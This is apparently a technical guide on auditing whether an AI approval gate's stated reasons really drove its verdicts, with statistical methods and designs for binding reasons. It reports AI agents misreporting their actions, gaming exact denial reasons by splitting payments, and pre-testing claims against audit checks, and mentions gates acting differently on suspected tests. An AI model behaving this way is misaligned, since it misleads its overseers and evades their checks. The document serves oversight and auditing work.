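| The model reasons at length before it decides | More, for which factors it names | Tested on risk scoring |
| The case includes details about who wrote something or when | Less | Tested on judges, older models |
| Several grounds would each be enough for a denial | Less, as a guide to what to change | Tested on explanations of exact rules |
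| The narrator does not receive the policy | Much less | Tested on explanations of exact rules, one model |
| The instructions stress safety and a component has failed | Less | Inferred from agents with broken tools |
| A user has said which outcome they want | Less | Inferred from exam questions |
| The log keeps the private reasoning | More | Inferred from exam questions |
| The model cannot decide without written steps | More | Inferred from reasoning tasks |
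| The model has practiced reporting known weights | More | Inferred from choices between options |

All six judges gave their verdict before their reason, so the table omits the reverse order and the experiment cannot show whether giving the reason first would have helped. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) addresses rationalization in model judges more directly.

None of these experiments used Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer or any other gate in daily use. Asking a gate for explanations during an audit may also change its verdicts. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites studies in which asking a model to explain itself made its answers less accurate. If a gate normally gives a verdict without a reason, the auditor should first run the same cases with and without the request for a reason and compare the verdicts.

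## Testing whether the stated reasons moved the verdict

An auditor has to experiment on a particular gate to learn whether its stated reasons moved its verdicts. The basic test is to change the fact stated as the reason in the narrative, resubmit the case and see whether the verdict changes. Most gates are more complicated than the points-based purchasing gate, so a full audit needs several more steps.

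### The audit in order

1. Freeze the gate. Keep the model, the written policy, the instructions and the settings as they were on the date of the verdicts, and run the copy where it cannot make payments. Marioriyad and colleagues set their judges to pick the likeliest wording every time, which reduces noise, but an auditor who did this to a live gate would be testing a different gate.
2. Draw a random sample of verdicts, including allowed actions. Before running anything, write down the factors each narrative names and which way the verdict should move without them.
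3. Rerun every case unchanged. The share of verdicts that change is the noise.
4. Remove each stated reason on its own and rerun.
5. Remove all the stated reasons together and rerun.
6. Change the factors that the narrative did not state, one at a time.
7. Swap cues that should not matter, and check whether any narrative mentions them.
8. Give a reader the narrative alone and ask for predictions of the gate's verdicts on new cases.

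*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, turns the fifth step into a score called the pivotal flip rate. The system lists the conditions that would reverse its decision if they changed. A minimal edit then makes those conditions false, and the score is the share of decisions that reverse. The score requires no human labels and also works for approvals. If a gate gives a known payee as its only reason for allowing a payment, it should deny the same payment to a new payee.

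The number of runs needed depends on the question. To describe a gate as a whole, an auditor can run each version once on several hundred cases. To settle a dispute about one verdict, the auditor has to run that case many times. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran each version of a prompt 30 times. In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code does in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it moved it by 15 or less, and they discarded everything in between. With 30 runs, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way, so a wide gap between the thresholds makes sense.

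### A worked audit

The points-based purchasing gate always gives the same verdict on the same payment. Suppose the company replaced it with a language model that reads the same written policy and explains each denial. The auditor's sample contains 300 denials whose explanations cite a new payee.

| Run | Denials that change to "allow" | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12 | 4% |
| Payee made a known one | 168 | 56% |
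| Agent's vendor label swapped | 36 | 12% |

Making the payee a known one changes 56% of the verdicts, but 4% change without any edit, so the edit accounts for about 52 percentage points. If the auditor treats the two runs as independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 300 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 300) = 0.060

or about 6 points either way.

The runs are not really independent, because both cover the same 300 payments and a borderline payment may change in both. The paired alternative uses only the payments that changed in one run and not the other. If b payments changed only after the edit and c changed only on the unedited rerun, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its margin is

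1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b − c is 156 regardless of how many payments changed in both runs. The margin of error is 5.7 points if all 12 payments that changed on the unedited rerun also changed after the edit, and 6.5 points if none did. The effect is so large that the choice of method hardly matters.

It matters more for the vendor label, a field naming the company that made the purchasing agent. Swapping the label changes 24 more verdicts than the unedited rerun does, a difference of 8 points. The margin is 4.3 points if the auditor treats the runs as independent, and between 3.1 and 4.4 points if they are paired.

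None of the narratives for those 36 payments mentions the vendor, but the gate might still mention it in a small share of such cases. If that share were p, the chance of finding no mention in 36 cases would be (1 − p)³⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true acknowledgment rate is below about 8%. This assumes the label caused all 36 changes. About 12 of them would probably have happened anyway, and with only 24 relevant cases the limit rises to about 12%.

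### What the unchanged denials mean

The other 132 denials stood even after the auditor changed the payee's status from new to known. The stated reason may be false in some of these cases. But the gate may also have counted the new payee and had enough other grounds to deny the payment anyway, as with the $6,000 payment that scored 90 points. Or the edit may have failed, for instance because the auditor left an email in the file that described the supplier as new.

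To distinguish a reason the gate used from a false one, the auditor should weaken the other grounds until they are no longer enough for a denial, then run the case with and without the stated reason. The verdict should differ between the two runs if the gate used the reason, but not if the reason is false.

Under the written policy, a payment to a known payee reaches 50 points only if all three other factors apply. Say they all apply to 90 of the 132 payments. The auditor attaches a purchase order to each of these 90 and runs it twice, once with the new payee (75 points under the policy) and once with a known one (45 points). The other 42 should have gone through once the payee was known, so something outside the policy must have kept them blocked. The auditor notices that the payees for these 42 have foreign names, so she changes them back to new payees and replaces the foreign names with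 domestic ones.

| Group | Further test | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with all three other factors | Attach an order, then compare a new payee with a known one | 80 verdicts differ | The gate counted the new payee, but other grounds were also enough |
| | | 10 do not | No sign that the gate counted it |
| 42 with fewer | Keep the payee new, change the name | 33 change to "allow" | The name decided, and the stated reason was false |
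| | | 9 do not | Unexplained |

Of the 132 denials, 33 depended on a name and had no other sufficient grounds. The stated reasons were true for at least 80 of the denials. The auditor should repeat the runs for the 19 unexplained cases, because a single run with 4% noise can mislead in either direction.

### How many clean cases are enough

An operator may want the auditor to certify that false reasons are rare. If 1% of the gate's stated reasons were false, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 299 would be 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. So if the auditor finds no false reasons in 299 cases, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of 5% requires only 59 cases, while a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If the auditor allows one false reason in the sample, the 1% limit requires 473 cases. The auditor has to choose the plan before starting, because anyone who keeps adding cases until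 the result meets the limit will eventually get a pass.

The certificate covers only the version tested and the kind of case sampled. A sample of denials provides no information about explanations for allowed payments.

A case that can't be tested shouldn't be counted as one where no problem was found. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes an automated check on agents' reasons that returns its lowest score whenever every change is smaller than the noise or the software can't extract any claims. Readers could mistake that score for a measurement. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that edits steps in a model's reasoning and avoids this problem by giving no score when it has fewer than two valid edits.

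Averages over stated reasons are also easy to improve without changing the gate. If a narrative gives four reasons and two of them matter, it scores 50%. Dropping one of the reasons that don't matter raises the score to 67%, and giving only one reason that does matter raises it to 100%, even if the narrative now omits the most important factor. The sixth and seventh steps guard against this by looking for influences the narrative omits. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* adds that an agent with access to the check can test its claims in advance and keep those that pass, so the operator should not give the narrator access to the audit tools.

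### Finding influences that no narrative mentions

The auditor in the example happened to test the vendor label. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. A language model read 30 sample cases, without the decisions, and proposed factors that might matter. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of every test case, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened it. The researchers counted how many decisions changed in each direction between the two versions. Noise alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, so a clear imbalance indicates that the factor influenced the decisions. They reported a factor only if the models cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision had changed.

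In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than other applicants with the same finances. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. That result took 2,500 applications, and an audit of 300 could easily have missed it.

Testing many factors also produces false alarms. If 20 factors have no effect on the verdict and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of factors tested, which keeps the overall error rate at 5% but makes weak influences harder to detect. They also tested in stages and stopped early when a result was clear or no longer likely to reach significance, which saved about a third of the runs.

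This approach asks whether a narrative mentions an influence at all. The causal-concept method in *Walk the Talk?*, by Matton and colleagues, goes further and compares how strongly each factor affects the answers with how often the explanations cite it. A second language model lists the factors in a question and rewrites the question with each one changed or removed. The researchers then collect 50 answers to every version. The effect of a factor is

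effect = average over its other values of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the mix of answers stays the same and grows as the two mixes differ. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the factors' effects and the rates at which the explanations present them as influences. Because 50 answers per question is still a small sample, a statistical model pools information from similar factors across questions.

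One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The low-income man had asked for help with measurements. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Factor | Effect on the answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation was −0.34. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question was undetermined, citing its ambiguity. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the model's caution about stereotypes. A gate could similarly deny a payment because of a sensitive detail but cite a lack of evidence.

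Across 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals are too wide to rank the models. For example, GPT-4o's 90% interval on the medical questions runs from 0.05 to 0.65. The pattern of which factors the explanations omit is more useful to an auditor than the score.

### Predicting verdicts from the narrative

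In the last step, the auditor tests the narrative as a whole, without first translating it into factors. A reader reads that the gate denied a payment "because the payee is new and it is outside working hours", then predicts what the gate will do with a series of similar payments. If the predictions are often wrong, the narrative is a poor account of the rule.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 help a reader predict the models' answers to related questions. Asked whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes, because people in Muslim-majority countries do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on the explanations were right only about 80% of the time. Explanations that people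 found more convincing did not lead to more accurate predictions (the correlation was about 0.01). Accuracy also did not clearly differ between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it.

Chen and colleagues also checked that the test could detect bad explanations. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, prediction accuracy fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. An auditor can copy this check by giving some readers narratives written for the opposite verdict.

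However, a reader may predict accurately without any explanation, so later studies compare predictions made with and without one, as Mayne and colleagues did to calculate an explanation's gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design to compare explanations written by the model itself with attributions put into words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses it with both people and models as readers.

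An unstable gate also limits how well anyone can predict it. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a reader who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both models, so instability explains only a small part of the shortfall.

The choice of reader can reverse the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior and found that the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific predictions in them were often wrong. An auditor should use several readers, including some as capable as the people and models that will rely on the narratives.

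A good prediction score doesn't show that the narrative gave the cause of a particular verdict, because a general account of the policy also helps readers predict. For a fair comparison, some readers should receive a text by a writer who saw only the policy, the payment and the verdict. If they predict as well as those who read the gate's own narrative, that narrative gave no extra help with prediction.

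### How the test can mislead

Few facts in a file are independent of the others. A known payee, for example, has past invoices, an older bank account and an entry in the supplier list. If the auditor edits only the status field, the gate may deny the payment because the file contradicts itself. If the auditor edits all the related facts, the result shows their combined effect but not the effect of any one. Either choice is defensible as long as the auditor reports it.

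Some edited cases look unlike anything the gate normally receives, which is why Shanklin and colleagues note that removing inputs can distort tests of faithfulness. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method from *Walk the Talk?* to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They preferred real records that differed from the original in one or two details. A gate's log may contain such records, for example a payment that resembles the denied one except that the payee is known. Allowing two details to change also reveals combinations that a one-at-a-time test would miss.

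Using language models to make the edits is convenient, but they often change more than they should. A quality check by Arcuschin and colleagues removed 42% of the proposed factors because the edits also changed something else. Karvonen and colleagues had another agent redo each edit from a short description, and about 90% of the results were reproduced. In a separate check, about 90% of the edits had changed only one thing.

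*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* requires each edit to change only one claim and not hint at the expected answer. Software checks the edit where possible. Otherwise, two validators that did not write the edit check it.

*RATE* (2024), a method for testing the models that score chatbot answers, deals with imperfect edits by rewriting twice. In a test of a gate, the editor would change the new payee to a known one and then change it back. The auditor would compare the two rewritten files with each other instead of with the original. Both have been through the editor, so any unintended changes it makes, such as tidying the grammar, should largely cancel out.

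Unstable verdicts cause a subtler error when an auditor samples only denials. The sample will include some cases that the gate would usually allow, and these will tend to flip to "allow" on a rerun, whatever the edit. Without the unedited rerun, the auditor would attribute those changes to the edit. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that the same model can also explain the same input differently on different runs, so a single run is not definitive evidence. The auditor should keep the narrative from every rerun. If the gate denies an unchanged payment five times and gives three different reasons, at least some of those narratives are incomplete.

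A gate that changes during the audit can create or hide an effect. Suppose the auditor runs all the unedited cases on Monday and all the edited ones on Thursday, and the operator updates the model on Wednesday. The comparison then mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the update. Running the two versions of each case one after the other mostly avoids this. The auditor can also submit the same 50 unedited payments every day and look for a jump in the number of changed verdicts. A version record like the one in Caputo's proposed dossier would show when the update happened, but not how much it affected these cases.

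### Trying the audit on a known rule

An auditor can measure how much the procedure misses by running it on a gate whose real rule is known. The original purchasing gate is a good one to start with, since its points show exactly what the audit should find.

The next test is closer to a live gate. Someone other than the auditor takes copies of the language-model gate and gives some of them a rule they must never mention, such as treating agents from one vendor as riskier. Other copies get the same rule with permission to state it, and the rest get no extra rule. The auditor then examines all the copies without knowing which is which.

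Arcuschin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 80 cases, planting each of 20 factors in both directions, once secretly and once openly. Their procedure found 34 of the 40 secret rules, got the direction right every time, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the software that checked for mentions wrongly counted related terms in ordinary financial reasoning as admissions. In the purchasing audit, a search for "vendor" could produce the same error whenever a narrative mentioned a vendor's invoice. In a separate check, the software matched human labels on 84% of 100 samples, and its errors were mostly of the same kind.

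Simulated data allow a similar check on explanations of statistical models. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) uses simulations in which the influential variables are known in advance. It measures how well the explanations rank those variables above irrelevant ones and how often they cite an irrelevant one.

An audit that finds planted rules may still miss natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that tools for reading a model's internal activity are good at finding behaviors that researchers trained into it, because these often leave traces unrelated to the current input. A natural influence, by contrast, is usually an ordinary detail of the case. Planted rules can also be stronger than any influence in a real gate, so the auditor should plant some weak ones, such as a rule that moves only 5% of verdicts, and report how often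 the audit finds them.

### What outsiders can do

| Access | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Compare similar past cases; run the prediction test on later verdicts | Cannot create the cases that the log lacks |
| Queries to the live gate | Run every step except freezing the gate | The operator may update the gate or treat test cases differently |
| Queries to a frozen copy | Run the whole audit | Must confirm that the copy is the gate that decided |
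| Model internals | Read exact probabilities and inspect internal activity | Current tools add little about causes |

Working from logs, the auditor can hide the verdicts on half the cases, give readers the narratives from the other half, and ask the readers to predict the hidden verdicts.

Most published methods, including *Walk the Talk?*, require only the ability to send questions and collect answers. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, an investigation with 10 to 15 edits cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, so 300 investigations would cost about $570. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study. An outsider who can query only the live gate should mix the test cases with ordinary traffic to make them harder to recognize.

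An auditor with access to the model may be able to read the probability of a denial directly. This would reveal a fall from 95% to 60%, which usually wouldn't show in a single pair of verdicts. The method works best for gates that answer without reasoning, because otherwise the probability depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

Reading the model's internal activity has been less useful so far. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behavior. They then added a tool that answers questions about the internal activity, one that describes it in words, or one that lists the concepts that appear active. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs often included both the edited detail and the behavior but almost never linked them. For edits that did change the behavior, the descriptions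 in words contained a causal link only 0.6% of the time.

Tools that alter a model's internal activity might do better, but the experiment did not allow them. Internal access may also be the only option when no clean edit to the case exists, as when an auditor wants to find out whether a gate behaved differently because it treated the case as a likely test. For most stated reasons, though, an auditor can edit the case and run it, so a frozen copy that accepts queries is more useful than the weights of a model that the operator has since replaced.

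## Building the gate so that its reasons bind

An audit finds false reasons only after the gate has issued them. An operator can prevent many of them by building the gate so that it can reach a verdict only through the reasons it gives. Such reasons are binding, meaning that if one is changed, the verdict has to be recomputed and may come out differently. In the purchasing example, the gate would have denied the payment whatever reason the narrator gave.

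### Tying the text to the verdict

The simplest method is a template. Someone writes a sentence for each rule in advance, and when the rule matches, software prints the sentence with the values from the case. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file format that could support this. Each rule has an ID, a condition and an effect (allow, deny or escalate), and may list the evidence it requires. The file has a version number, and every exception records who approved it, why, and for how long. Templates work well for conditions software can evaluate, such as the amount or the hour, but not for a condition like "the invoice looks forged".

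When a condition requires judgment, a language model can record its findings, and ordinary code can then compute the verdict from those findings alone. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a fact-checker that works this way. Two model roles propose quotations for and against a claim, and code checks that each quotation appears in its source. Another role then reads each quotation, without seeing which side it was meant to support, and decides what it establishes. Code admits the finding only if the two readings agree. A fixed rule then gives the verdict, for example "refuted" if at least one admitted finding contradicts the claim and none supports it. If no finding is admitted, the system gives no verdict. Depending on the models used, 77% to 81% of its verdicts were correct. Pavlíček and colleagues note that the record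 explains why the procedure permits a verdict but doesn't establish that the verdict is true.

In a third method, the model still decides the verdict, but a second component recomputes it from the stated reasons and rejects any mismatch. The purchasing narrative would fail this check because its two reasons add up to only 15 points.

Models' verdicts sometimes don't match their stated reasons. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes five replies in which a model's reasoning concluded that a claim was false, but its verdict field said "supported". Recomputing the verdict from the model's ratings of the evidence would have given the right answer all five times. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had models list the evidence on both sides of a claim before ruling on it. The correct label for claims with mixed evidence was "conflicting". GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for one side on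 27 of these claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 out of 33.

When the rationale and the verdict disagree, the error can be in the rationale. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5-mini rejected a correct assessment in its rationale but accepted it in its verdict. Recomputing the verdict from the rationale would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A gate that detects a mismatch should therefore hold the action and send it to a person, rather than automatically follow either the rationale or the verdict.

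Passing the check proves less than failing it. If the narrator had named "a new payee and an unusually large amount", the reasons would have added up to 55 points and matched the denial, even though the amount was below the limit. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares two rationales that both chose the better of two answers. They scored almost the same for supporting the verdict, but one accepted a miscalculation as correct. The second component therefore has to check each stated fact as well as the total. Even then, a model that has already decided can pick true reasons whose points match its verdict. Only having code compute the verdict from the findings guarantees that the final step used only those findings.

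Operators who still want a friendlier text for users can have one written afterwards, as long as the software labels it as a summary and links it to the binding record. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that stores facts and an agent's characterizations as separate types of entry. In their example, a parser finds three exceptions to an insurer's guidelines, and the agent summarizes them as "one material issue". The summary cannot overwrite the three facts, so the system can detect the contradiction.

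### What the purchasing gate would say

With binding reasons, the denial of the $3,200 payment could read:

> The gate denied this payment because it scored 65 points, and the gate only allows payments that score below 50. The new payee added 30 points, the time (23:00, outside working hours) added 20, and the lack of a purchase order added 15. During working hours, the same payment would score 45 and go through.

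Software fills in every part of this text from the record that produced the total. The amount cannot appear as a reason, because it added no points. If a clerk finds that the payee is an old supplier and corrects the entry, the code recomputes the score as 35 and the gate issues a new verdict. The first verdict stays in the log.

Suppose the gate also has to decide whether an attached document is a genuine purchase order. A language model can quote the order number and record whether it matches one in the company's accounts. Code then uses that record to determine whether to add the 15 points. The model never judges the payment as a whole.

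### Does writing the evidence first help?

The main evidence in favor comes from *Faithful or Fabricated?*. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple compared three ways of judging, using five small open-weight models that each judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

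In direct judging, the model gave a verdict and a short explanation. In criterion-by-criterion judging, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third procedure, it first wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It could not change the notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries and reach a verdict using only those notes.

The researchers added labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They also tried swapped labels and placebo labels, which looked credible but were uninformative. In a further test, they showed false labels, recorded the verdict, and then revealed the true labels. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

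| | Direct | Criterion by criterion | Evidence locked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties per 1,000 pairs, no labels | 0 | 710–840 | 824–937 |
| Ties with true labels | 0 | 76–215 | 825–925 |
| Ties with false labels | 0 | 71–210 | 823–923 |
| Ties with placebo labels | 0 | 95–240 | 816–928 |
| Verdicts changed after false labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift toward a padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
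| Shift toward a confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Criterion-by-criterion judging recognized most of the ties when there was no label, but it usually picked a winner once one appeared. It was also the procedure most easily swayed by padding and a confident tone. With padded summaries, 48% to 70% of its explanations echoed the cue, compared with 15% to 26% when the evidence was locked. A heading such as "fluency" may give the model a place to reward polish. An operator who only adds a checklist to a gate's instructions could therefore make the gate easier to manipulate.

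The locked procedure is impressively stable, but its judge nearly always answers "tie", which leaves few verdicts to change. The results do not show how well it would recognize a better summary. Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals. They also describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

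Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, found that locking the evidence before the verdict made stronger judges worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers with known human preferences. When a judge listed evidence and gave its verdict in a single call, it agreed with the human preference about 76% of the time. When a second call decided from the locked evidence alone, agreement fell to 71.7% for Claude and 70.0% for GPT-5. With locking, swapping the order of the answers also changed the verdict 8 to 10 percentage points more often.

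Both findings can be true. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges ignored labels on nearly equal texts, where losing detail does little harm. Singh's pairs had a preferred answer, and the notes sometimes left out what made it better. A gate has to both disregard a supplier's confident tone and catch the one odd line in an invoice.

Singh recommends keeping the evidence record but also showing the final judge the original material. That would probably restore the accuracy, but the judge could then decide on something missing from the record, and the reasons would no longer bind. A compromise is to let the judge read the whole file but only flag wrong or missing findings. The first model would correct the findings, code would compute the verdict from the corrected findings, and the log would keep both versions. Singh suggests allowing corrections but did not test this.

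### Bias in the findings themselves

Locking stops a model from changing its findings later, but the findings may be biased from the start. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues published shows the labels beside the summaries while the judge writes its notes, so a label could still influence which passages the judge quotes.

Suppose a model in the purchasing case decides whether a payee is new by comparing the invoice with the supplier list. If it is less likely to accept a match when the name is foreign, it will record some existing suppliers as new, and the code will add 30 points. The stated reason would bind and would match the policy, even though the foreign name had decided the case.

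This bias is easier to find than one spread across a whole verdict. The auditor can swap the name, rerun that one finding and look up the right answer in the supplier list. The operator can also keep the name from influencing the finding by giving the model a supplier number instead.

Adding a second model as a checker is of limited help. In tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, neither a larger checking model nor one from a different developer made the verdicts more reliable. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims, the fact-checker and the ordinary judges still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. An operator can run the same test by removing the relevant documents from a payment file and counting how often the gate still produces findings that settle the case.

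### What the log must hold

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an auditor can reproduce a verdict only if the rule always gives the same result for the same inputs. A language model does not guarantee that consistency. The log should therefore store the model's findings as inputs to the rule, so that the auditor can replay the rule without calling the model again.

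| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every input the gate read, with its value | To repeat the calculation |
| Versions of the policy, thresholds, model and instructions | To use the rule that applied on that date |
| Every rule that matched, including those another rule overrode | To separate the deciding rule from the others |
| The time of each model call and of the verdict | To see whether the text came before or after the verdict |
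| Discarded drafts and rejected findings | To count how often the gate replaced its reasons |
| Later changes to any input | To see whether an approval was still valid when the agent acted |

The third row follows Bhadane and colleagues, whose engine records the outcome each rule required and then applies the most restrictive one. The times have to come from separate calls because, as Singh notes, a model that reasons privately may have decided before it wrote anything.

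The last row covers reasons that were true when the decision was made but no longer are. In an example from Bhadane and colleagues, an agent approves an insurance claim of $4,800 under a rule for claims below $5,000. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their design cancels the approval and decides again. In 42 scripted cases, it identified all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, while a comparison system that never rechecked found none. The researchers wrote the cases and the rules, so this result shows that the design works as intended but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

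Replaying the rule shows that the verdict followed from the findings. To learn whether the findings were stable, the auditor also has to rerun the model on the stored documents. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe such a rerun, which feeds recorded tool results to a new model or prompt and compares the conclusions. They estimate that a record of a ten-step investigation takes 25 to 130 kilobytes, so storage space is not a good reason to keep less.

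### Forms that the model fills in

Vispute and Kadam's records include fields for what the agent intended, observed and inferred at each step. The agent fills these in itself, and Vispute and Kadam warn that it may rationalize or write something plausible but empty. They therefore use separate programs to check the parts that software can verify. These programs record every tool call in a place the agent cannot alter, then compare the calls with the agent's report. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region, but its tool call specified Ashburn. The comparison catches false reports of actions, but it does not check the agent's account of its intentions.

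Lumbroso argues that any form becomes a ceremony once people fill in its fields and nobody checks them. His own convention for recording decisions has a field for the evidence that would reverse the choice. When he audited ten entries written in live use, all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead. In the purchasing case, the equivalent would be "if this is wrong, the supplier is paid late". That statement may be true, but it gives nobody a way to test the denial, as the condition about working hours does.

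An operator can tell which fields matter by changing each one and recomputing the verdict. If the code never reads a field, the model can write anything there without changing the verdict. Such a field may still help a reader, but it belongs with the labeled summary.

### What binding reasons cost

A gate that needs admissible findings will often have none. The fact-checker built by Pavlíček and colleagues gave no verdict on almost half of 300 claims. It was right on 153 to 164 of the 300, counting an abstention as correct when the evidence really was insufficient, while one small model judging alone was right on 186. If the gate in OpenAI's illustrative count abstained on half of its 720 actions, people would have to review 360. Fact-checking rates may not carry over to payments, but the design by Bhadane and colleagues also made more work for people, escalating 14 of 43 proposed actions,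 compared with 5 for the system that never rechecked.

An operator can limit this drawback by keeping the model's verdict and replacing it only when the findings support a different one. This raised the small model's score from 186 to 195, about the same as asking it five times and taking a majority vote. Across all the models tested, the replacements overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts. But a verdict without admitted findings has no binding reason, and the gate should mark it as such for the reader.

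Fixed rules can also be too rigid. When Xu let a fixed rule decide alone, accuracy on claims with a clear answer fell from 78% to 39%, because the rule could not distinguish side issues from the main question. Using the rule only to veto the model's verdicts kept accuracy at 65%. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes two correct verdicts that failed a check because two passages supported the claim together but not separately. A purchasing rule could also block an emergency plumber who arrives at night without a purchase order. The company needs someone who can override the gate and record their own reason for doing so.

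The default decision affects which errors get through. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a model's preferred answer replaces the majority answer only if the preferred answer appears word for word in the evidence and the majority answer does not. A payment gate could send every doubtful case to a person unless a quotation from the file justifies allowing the payment. But a fraudster can write the required words into an invoice, so the code should accept quotations only from records that neither the agent nor the payee can edit.

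Locking also takes longer. In Singh's tests, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average output from 1,279 to 4,183 tokens per verdict. An operator may want to use it only for denials and large payments.

### Exact reasons and gaming

Giving the exact reason for a denial helps honest users fix their requests, but it also shows dishonest users how to evade the rule. Suppose the agent proposes a $6,000 payment to a new payee at 10:00, with a purchase order. The payment scores 30 + 25 = 55, and the gate denies it, citing the $5,000 limit. The agent then proposes two payments of $3,000, which score 30 each, and the gate allows both.

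It is better to repair the rule than to hide the limit. Hiding it would only slow this down, since the agent could find the limit by trying different amounts. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that depend on everything the agent has done so far, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to a violation. If the gate summed a week's payments to the same payee, the second $3,000 payment would bring the total to $6,000 and the score to 55, provided the payee still counted as new.

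Some changes an agent makes in response to a reason reduce the risk and are not gaming. If the company distrusts payments at 23:00 because nobody is there to notice a mistake, an agent that waits until morning has removed the risk. If it distrusts them because fraudsters work at night, waiting removes the points but leaves the risk of fraud unchanged. Before publishing its reasons, the operator should check whether an agent could change each factor without reducing the underlying risk. The operator should also take the facts from systems the agent cannot write to, because an agent told "no purchase order" might otherwise create one.

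If a limit is still worth withholding, the agent can receive a shorter explanation than the auditor, such as "payee and amount", but it still has to be true. An operator who names a false factor to mislead fraudsters will also mislead the supplier trying to correct a record.

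## How stated reasons affect the people and models that review them

Even a binding reason is of limited use if it doesn't help the person or model reviewing the verdict decide better. Recent experiments have found that a convincing narrative can lead a reviewer to uphold a wrong verdict, and that an elaborate one can raise doubts about a correct verdict.

### Well-written narratives that did not help

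*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested narratives explaining a statistical model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a narrative from each forecast's SHAP values. To hold quality constant, the researchers reused the forecasting model, instructions and language models from an earlier study in which such narratives had scored above 4 out of 5 for quality. The same two language models, not people, served as the readers and made 2,730 judgments about 60 weeks of forecasts.

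| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with a narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| The same, with a narrative about a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
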